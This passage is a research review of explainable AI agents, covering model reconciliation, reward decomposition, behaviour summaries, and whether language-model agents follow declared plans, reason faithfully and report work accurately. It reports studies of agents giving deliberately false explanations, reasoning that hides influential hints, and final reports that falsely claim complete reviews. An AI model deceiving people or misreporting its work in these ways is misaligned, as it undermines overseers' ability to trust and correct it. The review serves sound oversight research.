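The first study examined how people explain plans. Participants took the robot's role and justified 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants had to convince the teammate that each route worked and was the best available, and they mostly corrected every difference between the teammate's map and their own. Another ten had the same task but were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. Participants were more convinced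 that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the costs of different routes. Others left out facts that a teammate could work out by watching, such as that a corridor must be clear if the robot has just driven through it.

In the second study, 27 participants took the commander's role. They saw routes on 12 maps and had to judge whether each was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a mistake and lost five for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without penalty. Those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the routes correctly. They also usually recognised when a plan patch explanation proved only that a route worked. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

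The results suggest that people can use corrections to evaluate a plan, at least when their model differs from the robot's only in a map they can see. But the robot knew exactly what was on each participant's map, which it wouldn't in most workplaces. Participants also rated their trust only once, in a questionnaire at the end, and the robot's plans always worked, so the ratings don't measure whether people would trust an unreliable robot less.

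### When the agent doesn't know what the person believes

The 2017 method assumes that the agent has the person's mental model in the same format as its own. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes this as unrealistic for robots that assist people, because users would have to put great effort into describing everything they believe. Several approaches need less information about the user's beliefs.

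If the agent is unsure about only part of the person's mental model, it can list the possibilities. Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't know whether the colleague has heard about the ramp. Mentioning the two closures is enough only if they haven't. Adding that the robot cannot climb ramps covers both cases. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* calls this a conformant explanation, one set of corrections that works for every mental model the person might have. Alternatively, the robot can ask whether the colleague knows about the ramp and leave out the third fact if they don't. Asking also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it saves a longer explanation. The number of possible models also doubles with each uncertain feature, so ten features allow 1,024.

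An agent can also learn which messages help without reconstructing the listener's beliefs. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, tried this with a simulated warehouse robot that detours to a station before delivering a package. The station charges batteries and inspects fragile boxes. The robot's battery was full and its box was fragile. Participants saw the robot's movements and explanatory messages, and labelled each move as understandable or not. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, learned to predict the labels. The agent can then choose messages that minimise a total penalty, which counts each message it sends and each move it expects the user to find puzzling.

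The researchers recruited 45 people online and used data from 38, excluding seven who had found nothing puzzling even before any explanation. The tree scored 0.935 on data held back from training. It predicted that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would be enough to justify the detour. The minimally complete explanation would also have stated that this box was fragile, but users could infer that for themselves.

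However, the participants had all learned the same basic facts and passed a pre-test on them. A warehouse with new and experienced staff might need a separate predictor for each group, and a way to tell which group each person belongs to. The study also tested how well the tree predicted labels, but did not show new participants the messages it would choose.

The 2026 work on assistive robots uses a language model to predict what the user has misunderstood, based on the user's question and the robot's own data, such as its list of known objects. The robot doesn't need an explicit model of the user's beliefs, and it can correct beliefs unrelated to whether a plan is optimal. But the prediction can be wrong. If the language model wrongly predicted that the colleague already knew about the closures, the robot might talk about the ramp and leave out the facts the colleague needed.

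### When the person can't tell which plan is best

Even someone with all the right facts may not be able to work out the best plan, but the original method assumes that people can plan as well as the agent. That is reasonable with three aisles, but few people could find the best order for 40 deliveries in their heads. The 2018 study shows the problem on a small scale. In 40 cases the robot's route was already the best one on the participant's own map, but participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes.

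For some problems, the agent can't identify the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine discrete choices with continuous change, such as a robot that chooses routes while its battery drains. It notes that optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans. Comparing the plan with a specific foil avoids this difficulty, because the agent only has to show that its plan is at least as good as the foil.

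The agent can also simplify the problem by leaving out details or explaining one subgoal at a time, as *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests. The warehouse robot could describe only which aisles are open and how long they are, without mentioning batteries or chargers. The colleague then has less to work through, as long as the missing details don't affect the choice. But the book acknowledges that researchers are far from modeling people's reasoning accurately, so an agent can't yet predict how hard an explanation will be to follow.

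### Language models between a user and a planner

People may also need help finding out which of their goals are compatible. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system that answers questions about this in ordinary language. Users can ask contrastive questions, such as why a plan doesn't achieve a particular goal, but the system explains conflicts between goals rather than correcting false beliefs.

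Language models handle the conversation, while conventional software does the planning and works out the conflicts. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are at the same time. The current plan includes the match, and the parent asks how to find time to cook. One language model translates this into a formal question of type "how" with the goal of cooking dinner. The explanation software then finds the smallest sets of goals that can't be achieved together, and the smallest sets the parent could give up to resolve the conflicts. Another model uses the result to answer that the parent would have to give up the match. A third suggests questions to ask, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of any.

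The main study gave 131 people recruited online a harder version with 19 activities and 224 conflicts. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination of activities that scored the most points, which was 27. Of the 131, 66 used the language-model interface. The other 65 chose from fixed questions and received answers built from templates.

The language-model group scored 20.8 on average and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second found the best combination. People using the language models asked about half as many questions (11 versus 23), but one question such as "can I add any other goals?" could trigger many queries to the explanation software. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. In that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but they may have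 been more motivated. The study suggests that language models make asking questions more pleasant, but it does not show that they lead to better plans.

Fouilhé and colleagues also checked 100 of the questions by hand. The system had correctly identified the type of question and the goals in 91. In most of the other nine, it either asked for clarification unnecessarily or treated a new question as a follow-up and answered without consulting the explanation software. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The researchers didn't check whether the final answers matched the conflicts the software found, so a user could receive a wrong answer even when the software's explanation is correct. The interface shows users how the system interpreted their question, which helps them notice a misreading, but they have no similar way to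 check the answer.

### Corrections that are false

A planner can also generate false explanations on purpose. The search succeeds when the plan looks best to the listener, whether or not the corrections are true. False corrections are excluded only by a separate rule that every correction must agree with the agent's model.

Without that rule, the warehouse robot could tell the colleague that aisle 3 is only 7 metres long. This is one correction instead of two, and it makes aisle 3 look like the shortest route. Aisle 3 would still look shortest after adding all five true facts, including the ramp. A search for the shortest explanation would therefore return this false one instead of the true one. The colleague might then push a heavy trolley into an aisle that is twice as long as they expect.

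Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a similar case in a search-and-rescue team. A searcher takes a winding path because rubble blocks the direct one. A truthful justification would have to list every pile of rubble. Falsely claiming that a certain door is blocked is quicker and makes the path look sensible. Participants were divided on whether this was acceptable, though many approved. Approval was highest, at about 60%, when the teammate receiving the false explanation was a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would find out, approval largely disappeared unless the teammate was a robot.

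The survey also included the explanation that two areas of the building weren't connected, which was true but had played no part in choosing the path. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to it. Still, such an explanation isn't faithful, and it could mislead someone who used it to predict the searcher's next route.

People's approval of deception in a hypothetical emergency is a weak reason to let an agent deceive them, and a designer can prevent this kind of deception by keeping the rule in the search. Methods that learn from users' reactions need a similar restriction. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require messages to be true, so the designer has to exclude false ones from the set the method chooses from. Neither safeguard catches mistakes in the agent's own model. If aisle 1 has reopened but nobody has updated the robot's map, "aisle 1 is closed"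 passes the check and the colleague also takes the long way round.

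## Conveying what an agent prefers

A plan covers one task, but a preference also applies to tasks that haven't come up yet. If the colleague knows only that the warehouse robot is taking aisle 3 today, they can't predict its route tomorrow, when people will be standing in different places. If they know how far the robot will detour to avoid people, they can predict both routes. Model reconciliation can correct a mistaken belief about a cost, but usually only when the belief affects the plan being explained.

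An agent can state its trade-offs, show examples that reveal them, or summarise its behaviour. Stating them works best if the agent has an explicit cost function with a few terms that people recognise. Examples take longer, so they suit people who can train before they work with the agent. Summaries suit a supervisor who has to assess an agent as a whole or choose between two agents.

### Stating the trade-off

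Suppose the robot scores each route by adding 1 point per metre and 6 points per person passed, and prefers the route with the lowest total (all figures for the robot in this section are invented). The robot could list these weights, but "I'll go up to six metres out of my way to avoid passing someone" is easier to use. A colleague can apply that sentence to any two routes by comparing their lengths and counting the people on them.

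This gets harder as the number of terms grows. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, cites earlier work in which people found numerical rewards overwhelming when the agent's behaviour was complex. The agent can instead explain one choice at a time. Reward decomposition splits the value of each option into the amounts that the agent's different aims contribute. For a choice between an empty 14-metre route and a 10-metre route past one person, the robot could show:

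| Route | Distance | Passing people | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 metres, empty | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 metres, one person | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The longer route costs four more in distance but saves six by avoiding the person.

The calculation is less direct for agents that learn by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with a numerical reward. Such an agent estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in situation s. This is normally a single number, which gives no hint of the reasons behind it. If engineers label each type of reward c, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type and choose actions by their sum:

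Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all types c.

A display can show the separate estimates as bars. The agent uses the same numbers to choose, so the bars faithfully report its calculation.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such reward bars on 124 people without training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At 14 decision points they predicted which of four objects it would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw reward bars, another saw heat maps of the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

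At the end, the group with both explanations described the agent's decision-making significantly better than the group with neither. Overall, people who saw reward bars also gave better descriptions than people who didn't. But neither explanation made people reliably better at predicting the agent's next move. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and didn't improve during the session. At three points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best, apparently because both explanations together gave people too much to weigh up. At another point, everyone who saw only reward bars guessed wrong. The agent's own health was crucial to that choice, and people needed the heat maps to see this.

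Reward bars helped more consistently when people only had to identify the preferences. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities to drive on a simulated motorway and to play Pacman. Participants had to say which of two aims an agent valued more, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. Some saw the agent's most important decisions and others saw a random sample, and only part of each group also saw reward bars. The analysis included 127 people for the motorway and 159 for Pacman.

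The bars significantly improved accuracy in both settings. One driver's preferences had been hard to identify because it valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes. People who saw random decisions got 18% of the questions about this driver right without the bars and 44% with them. Yet people with reward bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who watched videos of the important decisions.

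A label on a bar can also mislead. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined which parts of a game screen influenced an agent's estimate of the reward for filling holes in the ground. The estimate depended on the scoreboard, which shows rewards the agent has already earned. An engineer should check what each estimate depends on before showing it to users.

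### Choosing examples that reveal a preference

People can infer a preference from what an agent does, but some examples reveal much more than others. Suppose the colleague knows that the robot assigns a penalty of 1 to each metre it travels, but thinks its penalty for passing a person is equally likely to be 1 or 6. The robot then takes the empty 14-metre route instead of the 10-metre route past one person.

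A common model makes the probability of choosing a route proportional to exp(−cost). Cheaper routes are more likely, but the robot might occasionally take a more expensive one. The colleague can update their belief in three steps:

1. If passing a person costs 1, the long route costs 14 and the short one costs 11. The probability of taking the long route is exp(−14) / (exp(−14) + exp(−11)), or about 0.05.
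2. If passing a person costs 6, the routes cost 14 and 16. The probability of taking the long route is exp(−14) / (exp(−14) + exp(−16)), or about 0.88.
3. The colleague's belief that the cost is 6 rises from 0.50 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

If the short route is empty and the long one passes a person, the robot takes the short route with a probability above 0.99 under both hypotheses, so the colleague's belief stays at about 0.50. To teach its preference, the robot has to show a case where avoiding people makes the trip longer.

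Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, taught people how a simulated self-driving car balances efficiency against keeping its distance from other cars. A program searched 21,216 motorway situations for the examples that should most increase a person's belief in the car's true objective. The best examples depend on how people learn, so the researchers compared several models of learning. One model assumed a perfect learner, who would need only one example because they could rule out any objective that predicts even a slightly different path. The other models allowed for people who can't make such fine distinctions.

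The analysis covered 161 people, each of whom saw examples chosen with one of the models. They then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence. Their score rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalised it in wrong ones. The most successful model assumed that people rule out an objective only if it predicts a path visibly far from the one they saw. Its examples led to significantly higher scores than the single example chosen for a perfect learner. Models that compared paths by their reward, as the exp(−cost) calculation does, tended to do worst. Showing more examples didn't in itself improve scores.

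However, the best model didn't significantly outperform eight random examples, which the researchers tested on another 28 people. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. They did worse on merges behind a vehicle than people who had seen neither kind. The researchers therefore added examples to cover both options and tested 53 more people. Combining this wider coverage with the best learner model did beat random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, without correction for multiple comparisons). The researchers had also picked that learner model because it did best in the first round, so the advantage needs confirming.

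The colleague in the warehouse could make a similar mistake by concluding from the detour that the robot never passes people. If the robot always takes the route with the lowest total of distance in metres plus a penalty for passing people, the detour shows only that the penalty for passing one person is at least 4. The robot could add an example in which it takes a 10-metre route past a person instead of a 20-metre empty route. This shows that the penalty is at most 10, so the colleague can tell that it is between 4 and 10. The true value is 6.

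Narayan tested whether people learn more from examples if they also have to explain their answers or correct mistakes. In the study, 39 people learned the preferences of two robots on small grids. One of the robots delivered packages, avoided mud and gained a reward for passing recharging stations. Everyone saw the same demonstrations and took practice tests with feedback. In these tests, one group predicted the robot's path, another also explained their prediction, and a third explained and corrected a wrong path. All three groups then predicted paths on new grids, and 30 people did so again a day later.

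The groups did not differ significantly on either day. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly overnight while the other group got slightly worse, which Narayan interprets as better retention. But this difference wasn't significant either, and one of the groups had only eight people left. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, while only two mainly copied earlier examples. Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted better, although they may have been better at this kind of puzzle to begin with.

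Which examples an agent should show depends on how people learn from them. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) describes separate sets of examples for people who imitate what they see and people who infer the reward behind it. People who imitate need examples close to the situations they will face, while people who infer the reward can learn from a few difficult trade-offs.

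### Summarising behaviour

Examples chosen for teaching require a known objective. A summary can instead start from recordings of the agent at work, most of which are too dull to watch in full. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the moments when the agent's choice matters most. They define the importance of a situation as the gap between the agent's best and worst options:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

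The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs simulations of the agent, keeps the moments with the largest gaps between the estimated values of the agent's best and worst actions, and shows each one in a short clip. A second version avoids near-identical scenes by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary.

In the first study, 40 people watched summaries of Pacman agents with different amounts of training and chose which agent should play for them. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of the game. In a second study with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped them distinguish the two weakest agents, which were the most alike. People's confidence often didn't match their accuracy. Both studies measured only how well people judged an agent's skill. Amir and Amir suggest that future studies test how well people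 can predict its actions.

A moment with high stakes may reveal little about a preference. When the robot made its informative detour, its options had penalties of 14 and 16, a gap of 2. In the uninformative case the penalties were 10 and 20, a gap of 10. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore pick the second case, from which the colleague learns nothing about how much the robot avoids people. In the experiments by Septon and colleagues, HIGHLIGHTS helped people identify preferences in Pacman but not on the motorway. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also argues that a gap in value is too narrow a criterion for choosing what to show.

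If the supervisor has to choose between two agents, the summary can focus on their differences. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) selects situations where the agents would choose different actions. In user studies, people compared agents more successfully with these summaries than with separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Before updating the warehouse robot's software, a supervisor could use this method to review only the trips on which the old and new versions take different routes.

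Language models can also summarise recordings of an agent's behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) converted 50 episodes of an agent's observations and actions into captions and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise the patterns. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning judged that the summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made themselves, and that 82% of the statements in the summaries were correct. For one agent, all the students who reviewed it rejected the summary's claim that it frequently checked for walls.

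In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS videos. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they matched a summary to the right agent. Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. The language model had received only captions and scores, so any reasons in the text were guesses based on behaviour.

### Reading several intentions from a graph

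A more systematic way to infer an agent's aims is to graph its behavior. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes graphs in which each node is a type of situation and each edge shows how often the agent takes a certain action and ends up in another situation. An analyst lists aims the agent might have, each defined as taking a particular action in a particular situation. The agent's intention to achieve an aim is the probability that it will do so from its current situation, calculated as the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead there.

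Suppose logs show that the warehouse robot turns towards shelf A on 80% of its trips down an aisle, and then lifts a crate on 90% of those trips. If there is no other way to reach A, the robot's intention to fetch a crate from A is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 when it enters the aisle. This figure combines how often the robot chooses A with how often the attempt succeeds. To separate them, Montese also calculates the highest value the intention could have if the robot always chose actions that serve the aim, which here is 0.9. The gap between 0.72 and 0.9 shows that the robot sometimes has other priorities.

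Agents often pursue several aims at once, but most existing methods assume a single goal or a set of unrelated ones. Montese gives the example of an automated car that intends to change lanes and stay safe. When another vehicle cuts in, the car can't do both, so it brakes. A useful explanation would include both aims and the fact that safety took priority. In ongoing work, Montese is trying to extract such priorities from behaviour and record whether each aim helps, hinders or has no effect on another.

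The basic graphs already work with data from real driving scenes and don't require access to the agent's software, so they are a good option when the agent's reward function is unavailable. But the analyst can find only the aims they thought to list, and a high score shows only that the agent's behaviour tends to achieve an aim, which could be a by-product of pursuing another.

### When there is no simple preference to report

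A learned policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, may have no compact preference behind it. The agent might avoid people in wide aisles but not in narrow ones, or treat some shelves differently for no obvious reason. One can always construct a reward that fits the policy, for example by giving a point for each action the agent takes. But such a reward is as complicated as the policy and doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do in a new case.

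An agent's apparent preferences may not match the reward its engineers wrote. Septon and colleagues gave one Pacman agent 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. The agent concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contained so many of them. The researchers had to study the agent's estimates and watch full games to establish its preferences.

The agent's estimates can mislead people too. In the strategy game used by Anderson and colleagues, reward bars showed large expected penalties for harming allies, even though the trained agent avoided attacking them whenever it could. The agent had sometimes attacked allies at random during training, and its estimates still accounted for this. Only eight participants noticed the problem, all of whom had seen the bars. The bars accurately showed the agent's calculation, but someone who took them literally would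 have expected attacks on allies that did not happen.

Learning the reward function itself also complicates explaining an agent's preferences. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found signs that a function trained on a simple grid calculated rewards differently from how its designers intended. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the agent divide its reward into parts without labels from engineers. In a submarine game, one part seemed to concern refilling oxygen and the other shooting sharks, but the researchers inferred these meanings from heat maps and the agent's behaviour.

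The objection is a good reason not to present a short list of weights as a complete description of a learned policy. Such a list can still be useful because, as Huang and colleagues point out, people need only a rough sense of the trade-offs to anticipate what an agent will do. Engineers can test the stated preference against choices they didn't use to derive it. If the six-metre rule matches 95 of 100 new choices and the exceptions all occur near the loading dock, the robot can report the rule along with that exception. If the rule matches only 60, examples from the different areas of the warehouse would help the supervisor more.

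In other cases, the agent's preference is incomplete. A robot that learned from demonstrations in empty aisles has no evidence about how much space to give people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot names the feature that its training left unclear and asks for demonstrations that involve it. The user study, with a real robot arm, compares this with a robot that only shows its current behaviour before asking for help. The robot in the study always names the right feature, so the study tests the value of the explanation separately from the difficulty of finding the gap. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds explanations to questions about people's preferences, and examines whether the explanations make the questions easier to answer and improve the reward the robot learns. An explanation such as "I haven't learned how much room to give people" also warns a colleague in the aisle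 not to assume that the robot will keep its distance.

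## Written plans and reports from language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses the actions and ordinary software carries them out. Langley and colleagues wanted agents that could explain themselves in words people understand, and a language model can write such explanations for almost any task in seconds. It is harder to determine whether the explanations match what the agent does.

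An agent with a conventional planner explains the same plan that its software executes. A language model instead writes its plan as text and then chooses each action separately, with the plan as only one part of its input. It can therefore skip a step without being stopped or triggering an error message.

### Four kinds of text

Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot and has to fetch a crate from shelf A (the details are again invented). It could write four kinds of text:

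| Text | Example | When the model writes it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plan | "Drive to A, check the label, lift the crate, take it to the packing table" | Before acting | What the agent will do, while people can still object |
| Running commentary | "Checking the label on A" | Between actions | What the agent is doing now and whether it has changed course |
| Visible reasoning | "Aisle 1 is closed, so aisle 3 is the shortest way" | Just before an action or answer | Why the agent made a choice |
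| Final report | "I checked the label and delivered the crate" | After the last action | What the agent did and what remains to be done |

The model writes the plan before it has seen most of the warehouse, so the plan may rest on wrong guesses. Commentary can draw on the latest sensor readings, but "I have lifted the crate" may appear before the gripper has confirmed the lift. Once written, reasoning becomes part of the model's input and can influence the next action, but the model can also rely on internal calculations that never appear in the text. The model writes the final report from whatever record of the task is still in its input, and it may describe a typical delivery instead of the one that took place.

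A log of the robot's actions and sensor readings is enough to check most of the plan, commentary and report. The log doesn't show which considerations led the model to its choice, so it isn't enough to check whether the reasoning is faithful.

### Whether agents follow their declared plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested three language models on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a simulated home, Mind2Web and WebArena have 1,341 and 204 tasks on websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems to fix. Each model worked under three conditions:

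1. **No plan.** The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next one. Researchers call this loop ReAct.
2. **Plan as text.** The model writes a plan first, and then the same loop runs with the plan in its input.
3. **Enforced plan.** The model declares one of four types of planning, and a fixed program passes the task to software built for that type.

The four types of plan differ in how much the agent can change them as it works. A predefined plan stays fixed, while a sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals. In search, the agent drafts several plans, tries each one and keeps the best attempt.

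A rule-based program checked whether agents kept to a plan given as text by matching each step of the plan to an action. A run passed only if the program found every step it could score, in the declared order. Extra actions between steps didn't count against the run. The warehouse robot would fail if it never checked the label, but not if it just made an extra stop to charge on the way to A.

The table shows the percentage of runs that passed:

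| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The figures for the first three benchmarks range from 12% to 45%. Oota and colleagues summarise them as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena results are less certain, because the paper's discussion gives higher figures (66–69%) than its table.

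Agents were much worse at keeping to long plans. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B kept to 66.7% of plans with fewer than four steps, 36.5% with four or five, 9.5% with six or seven, 1.2% with eight to ten, and none with more than ten. The longest group contained few plans, and the figure for the shortest varied widely between runs. The decline was much steeper than it would be if longer plans only added more chances to miss a step. An agent with an 87% chance of carrying out each step would complete 66% of three-step plans and 38% of seven-step plans.

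Enforcing a plan improved results as well as order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 44% of the ALFWorld tasks with no plan, 48% with a text plan, and 92% when the software always used search. It solved 36% of the SWE-bench problems when given a text plan and 44% when the software always used hierarchical planning.

The 92% overstates what an agent gains from being held to its own choice, though. It is the result for the best of the four types, which the researchers identified by running all of them on every task. When the model chose the type itself, it completed 72% of the ALFWorld tasks and about 42% of the SWE-bench problems. Search also tries up to four plans, each in a fresh copy of the environment, an advantage a physical robot wouldn't have because it can't reset its surroundings after a failed plan. Extra attempts explain only part of search's success, because three attempts without a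 plan, judged in the same way, reached 53%.

Neither the type of plan nor its apparent quality was a good predictor of how the task would go. The plan types the models chose worked no better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. On ALFWorld, a language-model judge gave DeepSeek's text plans an average of 2.84 out of 3 for quality, yet the agent failed more than half the tasks. How well a plan reads is therefore weak evidence for a supervisor deciding whether to approve it.

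Departing from a plan isn't always a fault, either. If a pallet blocks the aisle, the warehouse robot should change its route. On most ALFWorld tasks, DeepSeek declared a sequential plan, which by definition the agent may revise. The check covered only the declared steps, so it could count a sensible revision as a failure. Even under enforcement, DeepSeek finished every step of its hierarchical plans in only 0.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, although it solved 44% of them.

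The check also covers only the order of actions. It doesn't establish whether an action succeeded, and because it allows extra actions, the robot could pass after driving through a closed aisle between two declared steps. People also found it hard to judge whether a run had followed its plan. Two annotators agreed on 71 of 100 ALFWorld runs, a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34). The percentages are therefore rough, but the difference between short and long plans is large enough that considerable error wouldn't eliminate it.

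Reminding an agent of its plan is a milder alternative to enforcement. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel, Jabbarvand and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan. Periodic reminders reduced plan violations and improved results, but the agent performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Holding an agent closely to its written plan is therefore useful only if the agent can also correct a bad plan.

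### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) explains that researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by editing it and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer mostly stays the same, the text is weak evidence of how the model reached it. Even faithful reasoning can be wrong, for example when a warehouse robot relies on an outdated map.

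Early experiments gave reasons to doubt that models' written reasoning shows how they reach their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) found models justifying answers without mentioning the biasing features that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or removed steps to see whether models needed it. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that when models trained specifically to reason relied on hints, they still mentioned them less than 20% of the time.

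*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the answers they show users. It gave 12 open-weight models 498 exam questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint, and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A model can recognise the hint while it reasons and then leave it out of its explanation, so the short justification attached to an answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. The overall rate may not apply to agents at work, however, because the questions involved no actions. Some models may also have reached the suggested answer by an ordinary mistake.

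The text an agent writes just before an action appears to affect that action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models that handled files, some of them locked. In one version, the log gave the state of a file's lock and a later entry reversed it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated state, moving the file in 17 cases where the file was locked and in only 4 where it was unlocked. When the model reasoned first, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. The researchers also supplied reasoning that contradicted the log, and the action appeared to follow the reasoning. Someone reading the reasoning would have had a good idea of what the agent was about to do, even when the reasoning was wrong.

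Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had agents play poker in a simulator that could check every decision. The study tested separately whether an agent's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched that decision. When agents put the decision in a marked field, the action differed from it only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When software had to extract the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch was 22–26%, largely because the extraction was unreliable. Most of the real errors occurred between the reasoning and the decision. For instance, Haiku sometimes stated a rule and then misapplied it, nearly always by playing too cautiously.

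These results suggest that a short announcement such as "lifting the crate now" deserves more confidence than a ten-step plan, because the agent acts on it immediately. The experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that the shorter delay explains the difference. But they show that engineers should give the announced action its own field, so that people and software don't have to find it in a paragraph.

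Robots that run on language models need the same kind of test. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) examines models that write reasoning before they choose a movement. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which researchers can assess by comparing the reasoning with the action, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the action to depend on the reasoning. If somebody overwrites "keep to the lane" with "turn right", a mechanistically faithful car should turn right. An engineer could test the warehouse robot in simulation by replacing "avoid aisle 1" with "take aisle 1" in its reasoning and checking whether the route changes.

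A model that passes such a test on one task may fail it on another. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. What a model writes can be accurate and still omit a key factor. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced monitorability of the model's reasoning.

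### Whether reports of finished work are accurate

People often read only an agent's final report, particularly when the agent has worked unattended. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such reports by asking agents to review sets of files. They gave twelve models five tasks, including a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a summary of a software team's backlog. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks, so there were 1,140 runs in total.

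All the files for a task fit within each model's input limit, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. A program counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. A language model then judged whether the report was honest about any files the agent hadn't opened.

The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In those runs, it falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. The share of these incomplete reviews with misleading reports, meaning those that made the false claim or omitted the gap, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all runs, including those with complete reviews, about 55% of reports were misleading.

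The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. In a further experiment with six of the models, agents opened every file more often when they were required to delegate parts of the work to other agents. However, 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

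Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the work was done. They didn't test this explanation. They made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce false claims, so their percentages don't measure how often agents in general make them.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled real work conversations between software developers and coding agents and checked 435 of the agents' reports against the record of what each agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). The conversations came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ inside companies.

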